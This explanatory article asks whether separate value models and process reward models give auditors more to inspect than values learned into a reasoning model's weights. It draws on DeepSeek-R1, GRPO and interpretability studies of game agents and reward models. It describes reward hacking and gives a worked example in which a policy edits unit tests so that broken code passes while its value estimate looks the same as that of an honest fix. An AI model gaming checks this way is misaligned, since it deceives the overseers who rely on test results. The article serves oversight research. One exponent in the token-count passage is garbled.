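# Whether explicit value models were ever easier to inspect than values absorbed into policy weights

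## What a value model is, and how reasoning models came to do without one

A value model is a neural network that estimates how well unfinished work will turn out. Given a chess position, half a proof or the first forty lines of a program, it returns a number, such as the chance of a win or of a correct answer. In the early 2020s several research groups built language-model systems for mathematics around such networks, with one model to write the steps of a solution and another to score them. Reasoning models, which followed, are language models that write a long chain of thought, or working text, before they answer. They mostly run without a separate scorer. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is among the best documented. Any estimate a reasoning model forms of how well its work is going is in its weights and its chain of thought.

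The change matters for oversight because, on one view, the separate scorer gave auditors something to examine. They could give it a plan, read the score and investigate where the score came from. On the opposing view, the scorer was itself an opaque network, often wrong and easy to exploit, so auditors lost little when it disappeared. Readers need to know what these networks computed and what developers used them for to judge between these views, because the term "value model" covers networks with rather different uses. "Value" in this debate means expected success, not moral values or human preferences.

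### Policy, reward and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The *policy* is the model that acts. In a language model it produces the next token (a word or a fragment of one) or, on a coarser view, the next step of reasoning. The *reward*, R, is the score that training pays for an outcome or a step. In mathematics it is often just 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *value* of a state s, meaning the problem plus everything written so far, is the reward that the policy π will earn on average if it carries on from there:

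V(s) = E[R | s, π]

When the reward is 1 or 0, V(s) is the probability that the policy will finish correctly from s. A value model is a learned approximation of V(s). *S3AC* (2026) trains one in the usual way. A network predicts the expected reward at each token, and training reduces the squared difference between that prediction and the reward the finished answer received.

So a reward is a score on something that has happened, and a value is a forecast that depends on who will continue. A chess position that a grandmaster wins nine times in ten may be hopeless for a beginner. Similarly, a scorer trained on one model's attempts to finish partial solutions estimates that model's potential to reach the answer, as *SCAN* (2025) points out, rather than whether the steps so far are correct. According to *Athena* (2025), a strong model can reach the right answer even from incorrect steps, while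 a weak one struggles to reach it from correct ones.

### Critics, search evaluators and process reward models

A value model's first job is to reduce noise in training. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have widely used to train language models. The policy writes an answer, the answer earns a reward, and the update makes the tokens in well-rewarded answers more likely. Raw reward is a poor guide because an answer to an easy problem will earn 1 almost whatever the policy does. PPO therefore trains a second network, the *critic*, beside the policy. The critic predicts the reward to come at every token, and the update depends on the *advantage*, which is how much better things went than the critic had predicted. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so it adds substantially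 to the memory and compute that training requires. Once training ends, the policy can answer users without it.

A search evaluator, by contrast, works while the system is running. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a value network to estimate the winner from a given position, so it did not have to play every line out to the end. Its successor AlphaZero used a single network to output both move probabilities and the value estimate, so even in games the value model was not always a separate network. In these programs, changing the value estimates directly changes which moves the program plays. The counterpart for language models is *value-guided search*, which generates several continuations and keeps those that a value model scores highest.

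A *process reward model*, or PRM, scores each step of a written solution. Developers have used PRMs to choose among finished answers, to guide search and to pay rewards during training. Many of them are language models whose token-predicting output layer the developer has swapped for one that returns a single number. The name hides an ambiguity, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, trace to the training labels. If the labels record how often a step led on to the right answer, the PRM estimates value. If annotators marked each step as correct or incorrect, the PRM predicts correctness, and a logically correct step need not raise the chance of a correct final answer. (A true but useless identity in the middle of a proof is an example.)

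The distinction is less clear in practice. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution. A step counted as a major mistake if its information was incorrect or if the correct solution could no longer be reached without undoing it. The second criterion judges a step by what can follow it, not just by whether the step itself is correct. They also trained a model to predict, after every step, whether the finished solution would have the right answer. They called it an outcome-supervised reward model, but by the definition above it estimates value.

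### One bad step, with values and without

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes a way to score each step of a solution without human annotators when the problem's answer is known. A model continues the solution many times from each step, and the step's score is based on how often those continuations reach the right answer. Suppose a policy has written a three-step solution, and the model continues it ten times from each step. If six continuations succeed after step 1, eight after step 2 and two after step 3, the estimated values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. The drop from 0.8 to 0.2 marks step 3 as the bad one.

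With only ten tries per step, the rise from 0.6 to 0.8 could easily be chance, but the fall to 0.2 is more than three standard errors and probably is not. *Math-Shepherd* also gives a "hard" version of the label, which counts a step as good if at least one continuation succeeds. All three steps pass that test, so the hard labels contain no evidence against step 3. The faster procedure in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) splits a faulty solution at the midpoint and keeps halving until it finds where the success count drops to zero. It would also miss this mistake, because two continuations recovered from it, and would place the error later. A PRM can learn to flag only the mistakes that show up in its labels, but one trained on the fractions can estimate the value of a new step without running the continuations again.

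Now take the method that displaced the critic in DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average reward takes the place of the critic's prediction. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

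If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Software that divides by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives advantages of about ±0.87 instead, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on.

If the three-step solution is one of the two answers that scored 0, all its tokens get −1, and training penalizes the correct second step as heavily as the mistaken third. If the policy had recovered from the mistake and reached an answer that scored 1, all its tokens would have received +1, including those in the mistaken step.

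| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in ten continuations | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Estimated value | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Change from the step before | – | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| GRPO advantage, if the answer scored 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| GRPO advantage, if the answer scored 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Training can still work, because over many samples bad steps appear more often in failing answers than in successful ones, and updates that wrongly reward or penalize a step tend to cancel out. The policy may well learn to avoid the mistake, but nothing recorded during the run identifies step 3 as the bad step.

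GRPO still estimates V(s), but only for one state, the bare question before the policy has written anything. The group average of 0.5 is that estimate. GRPO calculates it directly from the rewards, without a value network, and makes no estimate for any later point in the answer. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

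A training method can drop the critic and keep the PRM. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO in which a PRM scores every step of every answer. The algorithm normalises those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. This version has no critic, but it would still treat the second and third steps of the example differently. Developers dropped the PRM later, for other reasons.

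### How the value model went away

Step-level scoring began partly as a safety proposal. Using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared supervising only a model's final answers with supervising its reasoning. Final-answer error rates were similar. Without a reward model, they were 23.5% for supervision on outcomes and 22.3% for imitation of human-written solutions. But among solutions with a correct final answer, at least 12.4% contained a faulty step when the team applied reinforcement learning directly to final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. This difference mattered to the researchers because a quick check will miss an error behind a correct answer. They were also surprised to find that the scorer trained only on outcomes agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcomes it had learned from,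 though they warned that this might be peculiar to their dataset.

A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Human labellers supplied about 800,000 judgements on the steps of 75,000 solutions, and the team trained a PRM on them up to the first incorrect step. The PRM scored a whole solution by multiplying its step scores, which gave an estimate of the probability that every step was right. Picking the highest-scoring of many sampled solutions solved 78.2% of a held-out set of competition-style problems, more than picking with an outcome-trained scorer or by majority vote. The team argued for process supervision partly on the grounds that humans can interpret it more easily. But they used this PRM only to select among solutions and deliberately did not train the solution-writing model against it, so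 they did not test how well a PRM would hold up under that kind of training.

DeepSeek's researchers tried it and gave up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained by what the field calls *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which the reward comes from something a program can check, such as a final answer or a set of unit tests. In the first version, R1-Zero, the policy wrote 16 answers to each question, simple rules scored them for correctness and format, and GRPO used the scores to update the policy, without a critic or a PRM. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

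The paper includes a short account of what had failed along the way. For PRMs the authors give three problems:

- It is hard to say what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unsatisfactory, and human labelling does not scale.
- A learned PRM leads, in their words "inevitably", to reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure. Retraining the PRM to keep up costs more computing and complicates the pipeline.

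They also tried to copy AlphaGo. They prompted the model to divide its answers into tagged steps, searched over those steps guided by a pre-trained value model, and used the solutions they found to train both the policy and the value model for another round. Text offers far more continuations than a board game, so the researchers capped the number of extensions at each point, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre solution. The value model was a bigger problem because its quality determined the quality of every search step. A fine-grained value model proved hard to train, so they could not get the policy and value model to keep improving each other as AlphaGo's had.

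The paper makes a separate argument against the critic, based partly on the extra computation it requires and partly on the nature of long reasoning. A critic has to predict the final reward from a partial answer, but a model that reflects and backtracks may later discard what it has just written. In the paper's test on the MATH benchmark with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ was at its usual value of 0.95. This parameter controls how much the advantage relies on the critic's later predictions rather than the final reward. Raising it to 1.0, where the critic's prediction serves only as a baseline to subtract, brought PPO nearly level with GRPO.

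This evidence is weaker than its influence might suggest. The comparison with PPO shows that a critic needed a lot of computation and was hard to tune, but not that it was useless. The paper reports no figures for the PRM or the tree search, and it acknowledges that these failures do not prove the methods incapable of producing good reasoning models. It also says that a PRM is good at re-ranking finished answers and helping a guided search, and that search with a pre-trained value model can improve results at run time. Liu and colleagues' survey similarly finds that PRMs beat outcome-based scorers at ranking candidate solutions but not as a source of reward during training, probably because small training sets leave them noisy. These networks were discarded because of their computing demands, training difficulty and reward hacking, and whether anyone could inspect them was not a consideration.

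DeepSeek still used some learned scorers. The final R1 was also trained on general requests, where no program can check the answer, and there the developers used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. These models score completed responses, so they are not value models in the sense used here. The developers used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in that stage, because longer use risked reward hacking. Other researchers still use parts of the older design. *S3AC* trains a critic for RLVR, *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes one that reasons in text before it gives a number, and *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) runs a tree search during training and works out step values backward from checked final answers.

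### What is public about current models

DeepSeek published enough detail for outsiders to say with confidence where R1's training used a value model. The leading closed developers publish much less. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought, but it did not release the algorithm or say whether it had used a critic or a PRM. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also leave much of how they train their current frontier models undisclosed.

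The claim that these systems run without a separate value model is therefore an inference, drawn largely from published recipes. It is reasonable, since even a developer who still trains with PPO does not need to deploy the critic. But it could be wrong in particular cases. A company could generate several candidate answers to a hard question, rank them with a learned scorer and show the user only the top-ranked one, and nobody outside the company could tell from the reply.

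In November 2023, the press reported on an OpenAI project called Q*. Commentators guessed from the name that it combined Q-learning, a classic method for estimating values, with tree search, which would have made it a language-model system similar to AlphaGo. OpenAI has not published a technical description that would confirm this, and the reports are not evidence that any deployed model used a value model.

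## What it would mean for a value model to be inspectable

Suppose a developer did keep a value model and agreed to share it. What an outside auditor could learn from it depends on what "inspectable" means. In a weak sense, it means that the auditor can download the file. In a strong sense, it means that the auditor can tell from the file what the system is likely to do. The claim that value models gave auditors something useful to examine needs five premises:

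1. *Access*: the value model is a separate object, and auditors can obtain it and run it on inputs they choose.
2. *Readability*: people can understand its output, meaning what quantity the number stands for and, ideally, what in the input produced it.
3. *Accuracy*: the output is right. If the model gives 0.7 to a batch of partial solutions, the policy goes on to complete about 70% of them correctly.
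4. *Robustness*: the output stays right when search or training favours work that scores highly.
5. *Bearing on behaviour*: knowing the output helps an auditor predict or explain what the system does.

Auditors can use the same conditions to test anything else they might examine, such as a policy's hidden states (the activations inside the network) or its chain of thought.

### Why a separate file is not enough

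An auditor who has a critic's weights can run it on any partial answer and get a number, so the critic passes the access test. But the number comes from a network that may have billions of parameters, and the auditor can't tell just from having the weights which features of the answer raised or lowered it.

Even the meaning of a value model's score can be unclear. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to score each *prefix*, meaning the problem plus the answer so far, by its prospects of ending in a correct answer. The scores lie between 0 and 1, like probabilities, but the training deliberately pushes the scores of successful and failed attempts apart, so a score of 0.8 need not mean that eight in ten continuations succeed. The paper therefore calls the output a success score rather than a strictly calibrated probability.

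Gao and colleagues also criticise implicit PRMs, which score a step by how much more likely it is under one language model than under a reference model. Training constrains only the total score for a finished answer. If a three-step answer should total 2, step scores of 2, 0 and 0 fit as well as 0, 1 and 1. They warn that how the total is divided among the steps may reflect formatting rather than the quality of each step.

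To check a value model's accuracy, the auditor also needs the policy, which has to finish many partial answers so that the auditor can count the successes. With 100 continuations from a state whose true value is 0.3, the measured success rate has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. The auditor also needs the right version of the policy, because a critic saved halfway through a training run may be accurate for the policy at that point but not for the final one. Gao and colleagues note that the chance of success from the same prefix can change as training changes the policy, so they keep updating their scorer on recent attempts.

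A value model can be accurate on average without being robust. If ten partial solutions each have a true value of 0.5, and a value model overrates or underrates each by 0.2, independently and with equal probability, its errors average out to zero. But the chance that it overrates at least one is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. A search that keeps the top-scoring solution will therefore almost always keep one scored 0.7. Training a policy against the scores can make this worse through reward hacking.

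Whether a value network affects a system's behaviour depends on how developers use it. A network that evaluates options during search steers the system, while a critic that developers set aside after training does not. The critic's estimates might still help an auditor predict how often the policy will succeed, but only while they match the policy in use.

### Who has made the claim

None of the statements below asserts all five premises about a value network, though several come close to parts of the claim. OpenAI's announcement of the work by Lightman and colleagues, *improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, describes process supervision as "more likely to produce interpretable reasoning", meaning the text that a model writes after training with feedback on each step. Lightman and colleagues' own remark about ease of interpretation is about the feedback. Neither remark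 is about whether people could understand the scoring network. The statement about reasoning was also a prediction rather than a result, because the team did not train its solution-writing model against the PRM.

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture for autonomous machines with a separate cost module. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, this module outputs a single number for the machine's predicted level of discomfort. It combines a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" with a critic, a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost. Training cannot change the intrinsic cost, which covers such things as damage to the machine or violations of built-in rules. On a colloquium slide, LeCun (2022) described the trainable part as equivalent to a critic in reinforcement learning. So the value model in this design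 is an ordinary learned network. The intrinsic cost, which people specify directly and might therefore hope to read, corresponds to the reward with its sign reversed.

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post written soon afterwards, comes closer to the claim. It argues that interpretability "becomes much easier" in such a system because the agent uses a world model to plan explicitly. People could check a plan for catastrophic outcomes before the agent carried it out. This argument depends much more on the world model, which predicts what will happen, than on the cost module, which scores the prediction. People would also first have to understand the world model's hidden states, which is a large proviso. The post adds that training might blur the lines between modules. The world model could then learn part of the job of choosing actions, which would undermine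 the interpretability the design was supposed to provide.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) makes a more recent claim that does concern value estimates. It starts from ordinary reward models, which learn from preference data to score finished answers. When these models scored only the first halves of two answers, they picked the better answer 48% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. The models are separate files that anyone with access can run, but their scores partway through an answer are mostly noise. Nikulkov trained them so that the score at every token predicts the final score, which raised the range to 58–89%.

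Nikulkov lists interpretability first among the benefits. In one example, an answer lists the Fibonacci numbers but has 10 where 8 belongs. The retrained model's score drops sharply at the 10 and then partly recovers, while the ordinary model's score fluctuates throughout. An auditor could use the drop to find the mistake. The recovery is harder to interpret. If the reward required a perfect list, nothing written after the 10 could earn it. The reward may allow partial credit, or the model's estimate may be wrong, and an auditor couldn't tell which from the curve alone. Nikulkov also cautions that the scores forecast the outcome and do not grade the text so far.

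### The case against

Commenters on the forum post about LeCun's design made much of the opposing case. One objected that the system would still be "a big old pile of vectors", with a cost function whose meaning people might not understand. Another thought that dividing a system into parts would help if the part labelled "world model" did what people would call world modelling, but that training might instead produce components that pursue their own objectives. A third was moderately optimistic that a value function could remain just a value function, because designers can tailor it narrowly to that job. They disagreed partly about whether a module's name reliably describes what it has learned.

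*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* examines the claim that LeCun's architecture could lead to "controllable and steerable" AI. The post argues that this would require solving a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost, the hard-wired part of the design. People can know exactly what they wrote in such a module and still not know whether it will produce the behaviour they wanted.

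Critics can also point out that a value model learns by having its errors corrected. In the published conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains, while discussing value-guided search, that reinforcement learning uses the outcome of a finished game to correct a value function that overestimated or underestimated earlier positions. An auditor who sees the estimate but not the outcome has no such correction to rely on.

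These objections refute the claim that value models were transparent, but they are weaker against the claim that a policy with a value model was easier to inspect than a policy without one, because a policy is also just a collection of vectors. Another commenter made a similar comparison about LeCun's architecture, suggesting that interpretability might be extraordinarily hard there but even harder under other approaches.

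A value model has one advantage over a policy's hidden states, which is that its developer trains a chosen output towards a known target. Auditors therefore know what the number should represent and can measure how far it misses. To counter this, critics need evidence that the errors were frequent or exploitable enough to mislead auditors, or that auditors can get the same information from the policy itself.

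### What the number leaves out

Even a perfect value model combines what earns the reward, how skilled the policy is and how difficult the remaining task is into one number. A value of 0.3 might mean that the policy has just made a mistake on a problem it usually solves. It might also mean that every step so far is correct but the problem is hard, or that most models would solve the problem but this policy is weak. A faulty checker that rejects most correct answers could produce the same number.

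Auditors can separate some of these cases with further evidence. If the value was 0.9 one step earlier, the latest step is the most likely cause. If a stronger policy succeeds 95% of the time from the same point, the original policy's lack of skill is probably the problem. But strong policies can recover from mistakes, so the existing steps may still contain errors. Skill and difficulty also cannot be fully separated, because how hard a problem is depends on the solver.

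Step scores that work well for training also depend on a policy. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that any policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal PRM when a verifier is available or continuations can be run. Different policies generally have different advantage functions, so two PRMs could give the same step different scores and both be optimal in this sense. An auditor could not conclude from their disagreement that either was faulty.

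### Two policies with the same value

Some of the missing information would matter a great deal to an auditor. Suppose a program has a bug, and a checker pays a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. Policy A fixes the bug with probability 0.9 and fails the rest of the time. Policy B never fixes the bug. With probability 0.9 it edits the tests so that the broken program passes, and otherwise it fails too. The value of each policy at the start is

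V = P(fix) × R(fix) + P(edit tests) × R(edit tests)

The checker gives a reward of 1 in both cases, so V is 0.9 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 0.9 for policy A and 0 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for policy B. A perfect value model outputs 0.9 for each. If it gave policy B a lower number because of the tampering, it would be less accurate.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of fixing the bug | 0.9 | 0 |
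| Probability of editing the tests | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value if the checker accepts edited tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value if the checker restores the original tests first | 0.9 | 0 |

Following the value over time may not help either. It starts at 0.9 for both policies and rises to 1 once policy A has fixed the bug or policy B has edited the tests. A policy that rarely tampers and usually fails would be easier to catch, because its value might start at 0.2 and jump to 1 when it edits the tests. The more often a policy tampers, the higher its value is beforehand and the smaller the jump. Even after a large jump, the auditor has to look at the edit to discover that it was tampering.

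The value shows how much reward each policy can expect, but not which behavior produces it. The defect here is in the reward, because the checker rewards edited tests. If the checker is a program, an auditor could find the defect by reading its code, whether or not the system has a value model. This is harder when the reward comes from a learned network, as in Nikulkov's experiments.

A PRM trained on human judgements of each step, like the one Lightman and colleagues built for mathematics, might catch the tampering. If annotators had marked edits to the tests as wrong, the PRM could give such an edit a low score even though the edit raises the expected reward. The score would then be useful to the auditor because it differed from the value.

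## What researchers have read out of explicit value models

The best evidence that people can read a value model comes from games. Because the rules are fixed, researchers can work out what a good estimate should depend on and check whether the network's estimate depends on it.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so nobody had told it that a rook is worth more than a bishop. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked whether its value estimates nevertheless followed the concepts that human players use. They described each position by a list of numbers, c, such as how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side had than the other. They then fitted a short formula to the network's value output, v:

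v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

The tanh function maps its input to a value between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Each weight in w measures how much one item on the list moves the estimate, and b is a constant. Suppose the weights are 0.1 for a pawn and 0.5 for a rook, and b is zero. A player who is a rook up and two pawns down then gets tanh(0.5 − 0.2), or about 0.29, a modest advantage. That calculation is easy to follow by hand, but the real estimate comes from a network with twenty blocks of layers.

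The team fitted the formula to 100,000 positions at each of a series of checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training. By about 128,000 training steps out of a million, the piece weights had approached the conventional values of three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. A second version used six evaluation functions from Stockfish, a chess engine with hand-written rules for scoring features such as material and king safety. Material began to predict AlphaZero's value at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility began to do so at 32,000.

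Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between checkpoints before he saw these results. He thought that the 16,000-step version evaluated material only crudely, and that the 32,000-step and 64,000-step versions differed mainly in how they handled king safety. His notes fit the weights well, though they are one expert's impressions of 100 games per pairing.

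The paper gives the weights but no figure for how closely the formulas reproduce the value output. This is a serious gap because a formula can have sensible weights and still miss much of what the network computes. For example, the piece-count formula gives the same value to any two positions with the same pieces, even if one side is about to be checkmated in one of them. The paper reports an r² above 0.75 (where 1 is a perfect fit) for predicting Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's hidden states, but this measures how much of a human-written evaluation people can recover from the network, not how much of the network's own value human concepts explain. The 2021 paper says the hidden states can "reliably reconstruct" many human concepts. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), adds the qualification "at least in part".

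The method also finds correlations, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. If positions with safe kings tend to have some other feature that AlphaZero responds to, king safety will get a weight in the formula even if the network never computes it. The formula includes only six concepts, so it can't reveal any others that the network uses.

### Tracing an estimate to objects on the screen

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues examined the internals of an agent's neural network. They trained the agent with PPO to play CoinRun, a video game in which it has to dodge buzzsaws and enemies and reach a coin at the end of each level. The coin is the only reward, so the value output is roughly the probability of completing the level, with a small discount for delay.

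Their main tool was *attribution*, which divides a network's output among the activations at an earlier layer. Their version scales a layer's activations up from zero to their actual strength and adds up how much each one moves the value along the way. The contributions sum to the difference between the actual value and the value with that layer at zero. They then grouped the contributions into a handful of features and looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly. They recognised coins, buzzsaws and moving enemies. Coins usually raised the value, and hazards usually lowered it.

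The team used the same tool to explain some of the value model's mistakes, searching for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value estimate implied. In one case, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent itself, crouching against a mottled wall. Neither error lasted long enough to change how the agent played. An auditor with only the value estimate would have seen the nine-point drop but not its cause.

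To check their reading, the researchers edited the network so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature. Over 10,000 levels, the edited agent failed 12.76% by hitting a buzzsaw, up from 0.37%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised failures caused by those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%.

The edit raised the share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, but making the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent raised it to 32.20%. The edit therefore had only about 39% of the effect of complete blindness to buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure increased this to about 50% at most before it damaged the agent's other abilities. The network evidently had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the researchers had missed.

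The edit also tested something slightly different from what attribution measures. In this network, one final layer outputs both the value and the policy's preferences among its nine actions. Removing the buzzsaw feature changed how the agent played, which is good evidence that the feature matters but doesn't show that attribution had divided the *value* correctly. Some of the divisions looked odd. In one image, the buzzsaw feature made a positive contribution at one spot and a negative one right beside it.

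The researchers suspect that correlated features cause this. Suppose coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, and the value should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimates would be almost identical, but in the second case an auditor would conclude that walls are a bad sign. Attribution was strangest in frames with extreme outputs, including the false buzzsaw, and an auditor would particularly want to understand those frames.

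AlphaZero also computes its value and move probabilities from shared layers, so neither of these studies examined a separate value network. Both relied on one output with a known meaning, which the researchers could trace backwards or fit a formula to.

Readability also depended on how the agent was trained. Hilton and colleagues trained one agent on just 100 fixed levels. It completed more than 99.9% of them, but its value estimate rose smoothly, as if it had memorised the time left in each level, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. Two researchers rated the features of several agents trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they judged 20% interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000. The team proposed that interpretable features tend to appear when the training material is diverse enough. They call this the *diversity hypothesis*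 and describe it as "highly unproven", since the ratings were subjective and the raters could sometimes guess which agent they were looking at.

### Changing one thing at a time

An auditor can also study a value network by changing its input, without examining its internals. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, using a PPO critic trained on Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 for each point of health it gains or loses.

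The rules of Crafter determine what many changes to a scene should do to its value. For example, the agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. The researchers took scenes from just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions of each, which differed only in whether the diamond and the pickaxe were present. A critic that has learned the rule should give its highest value to the version with both.

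| Expected ordering | Scenes tested | Held in | Expected from random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
| Diamond with iron pickaxe beats the other three versions | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe beats the other three versions | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Visible water adds most when health and drink are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% | 23% |
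| A visible cow adds most when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.2% | 23% |

These rates are far above chance, but a critic could pass the diamond test without representing that the agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. For example, a critic could start from a value of 1, add 0.5 for any visible diamond and add 0.2 for any iron pickaxe. It would value the version with both at 1.7, and the others at 1.5, 1.2 and 1. A stricter test would check whether the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't. The water and cow tests make this kind of comparison, so they are better evidence that the critic combines facts about the scene.

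Another result in the paper counts against the simple adding-up explanation. The researchers swapped inventories between early and late scenes from the same episode, and the later inventory lowered the critic's estimate for both scenes in 89% of 10,000 episodes. The agent has no memory, so its inventory is a clue to how many achievements it has completed and how few points remain. A critic that usually lowers its estimate when the agent has more items is unlikely to add a fixed bonus for a pickaxe.

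This finding also reveals a problem with the method. Removing a pickaxe takes away both the tool and the evidence that the agent has already earned the points for making it, so the critic may raise its estimate because those points seem still available. Naderi and colleagues partly addressed this by excluding scenes in which the agent had the materials to make a replacement. For stone, which is everywhere in Crafter, they found that the critic typically gave scenes a *lower* value with the required pickaxe than without it. All the results come from a single training run, and all the diamond scenes come from moments when the agent was about to succeed.

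The critic also helped to explain why the agent died by walking into lava in 69% of episodes. Just before it did so, the critic's value was negative 72% of the time. Death by lava does not reduce the agent's reward, whereas slow starvation reduces it by 0.1 for every point of health lost. Even a loss that the agent later recovers lowers the total, because the critic discounts future rewards by 1% per step. Losing a point now subtracts 0.1, and regaining it ten steps later adds only about 0.09. Once the agent has collected nearly everything, it can therefore expect a slightly negative total from staying alive.

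The researchers trained another agent with a 2-point penalty for dying. It stopped walking into lava and did better at the two hardest achievements. The critic's negative values suggested that the reward was causing the lava deaths, though the deaths themselves could be counted without a critic. The 72% figure would be more informative beside the rate for other late scenes, since the critic's estimates are close to zero for much of a typical episode.

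### Every one-word answer

Researchers can score every possible one-token answer to a prompt because a language model's vocabulary is finite, whereas nobody can list every chess position. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open-source reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 candidates depending on the model. These models score finished responses rather than partial ones, but the same procedure would work on a value model.

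The complete rankings showed differences between models that a few test questions could easily have missed. One model put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. The first model's lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the second's were mostly fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers think this probably comes from training data in which such words appear disproportionately often in rejected responses. Several models also favoured common words, even after the researchers allowed for how positive the words were.

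The researchers tried a similar analysis on language models' own token probabilities, and it mostly turned up common words such as "The" and "A". This is weak evidence that explicit scorers are easier to inspect, because a policy's probabilities reflect both what makes a good answer and what usually comes next in English. They add that a different prompt might have given more comparable results.

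Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion two-token answers and 2 × 10¹ⵠthree-token answers. At a million answers per second, scoring every single-token answer would take about an eighth of a second, every two-token answer under five hours, and every three-token answer 66 years. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method that searches for sequences with extreme scores. Such a search can find bad answers with high scores, but can't prove that it has found them all.

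Even the single-token results hold only for the prompt the researchers used. Asking for the "worst" thing instead did not exactly reverse the ranking, because some words scored well under both prompts and many scored badly under both. An auditor of a reasoning model would face a different "prompt" at every step, because each partial solution changes what counts as a good continuation.

Ordinary reward models also score partial solutions badly, as Nikulkov's experiments with half-finished answers showed. An auditor therefore could not get a readable curve like his just by running an ordinary reward model on shorter and shorter pieces of text. Even the best of the models he retrained to score every token misranked about one pair in nine. His Fibonacci example is persuasive because anyone can spot the wrong number and so see that the score should drop there.

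### What carries over to open-ended reasoning

The studies of games relied heavily on known rules. Naderi and colleagues could say which scene deserved the higher value because the game's code determines what an iron pickaxe can be used for. Mathematics with checkable answers allows a similar test, in which an auditor replaces a correct line with an incorrect one and sees whether the value falls. But strong policies can recover from errors, so a critic whose value barely changes might be right. For a research plan or a legal argument, there may be no program that can determine which version deserves the higher value, and experts might disagree.

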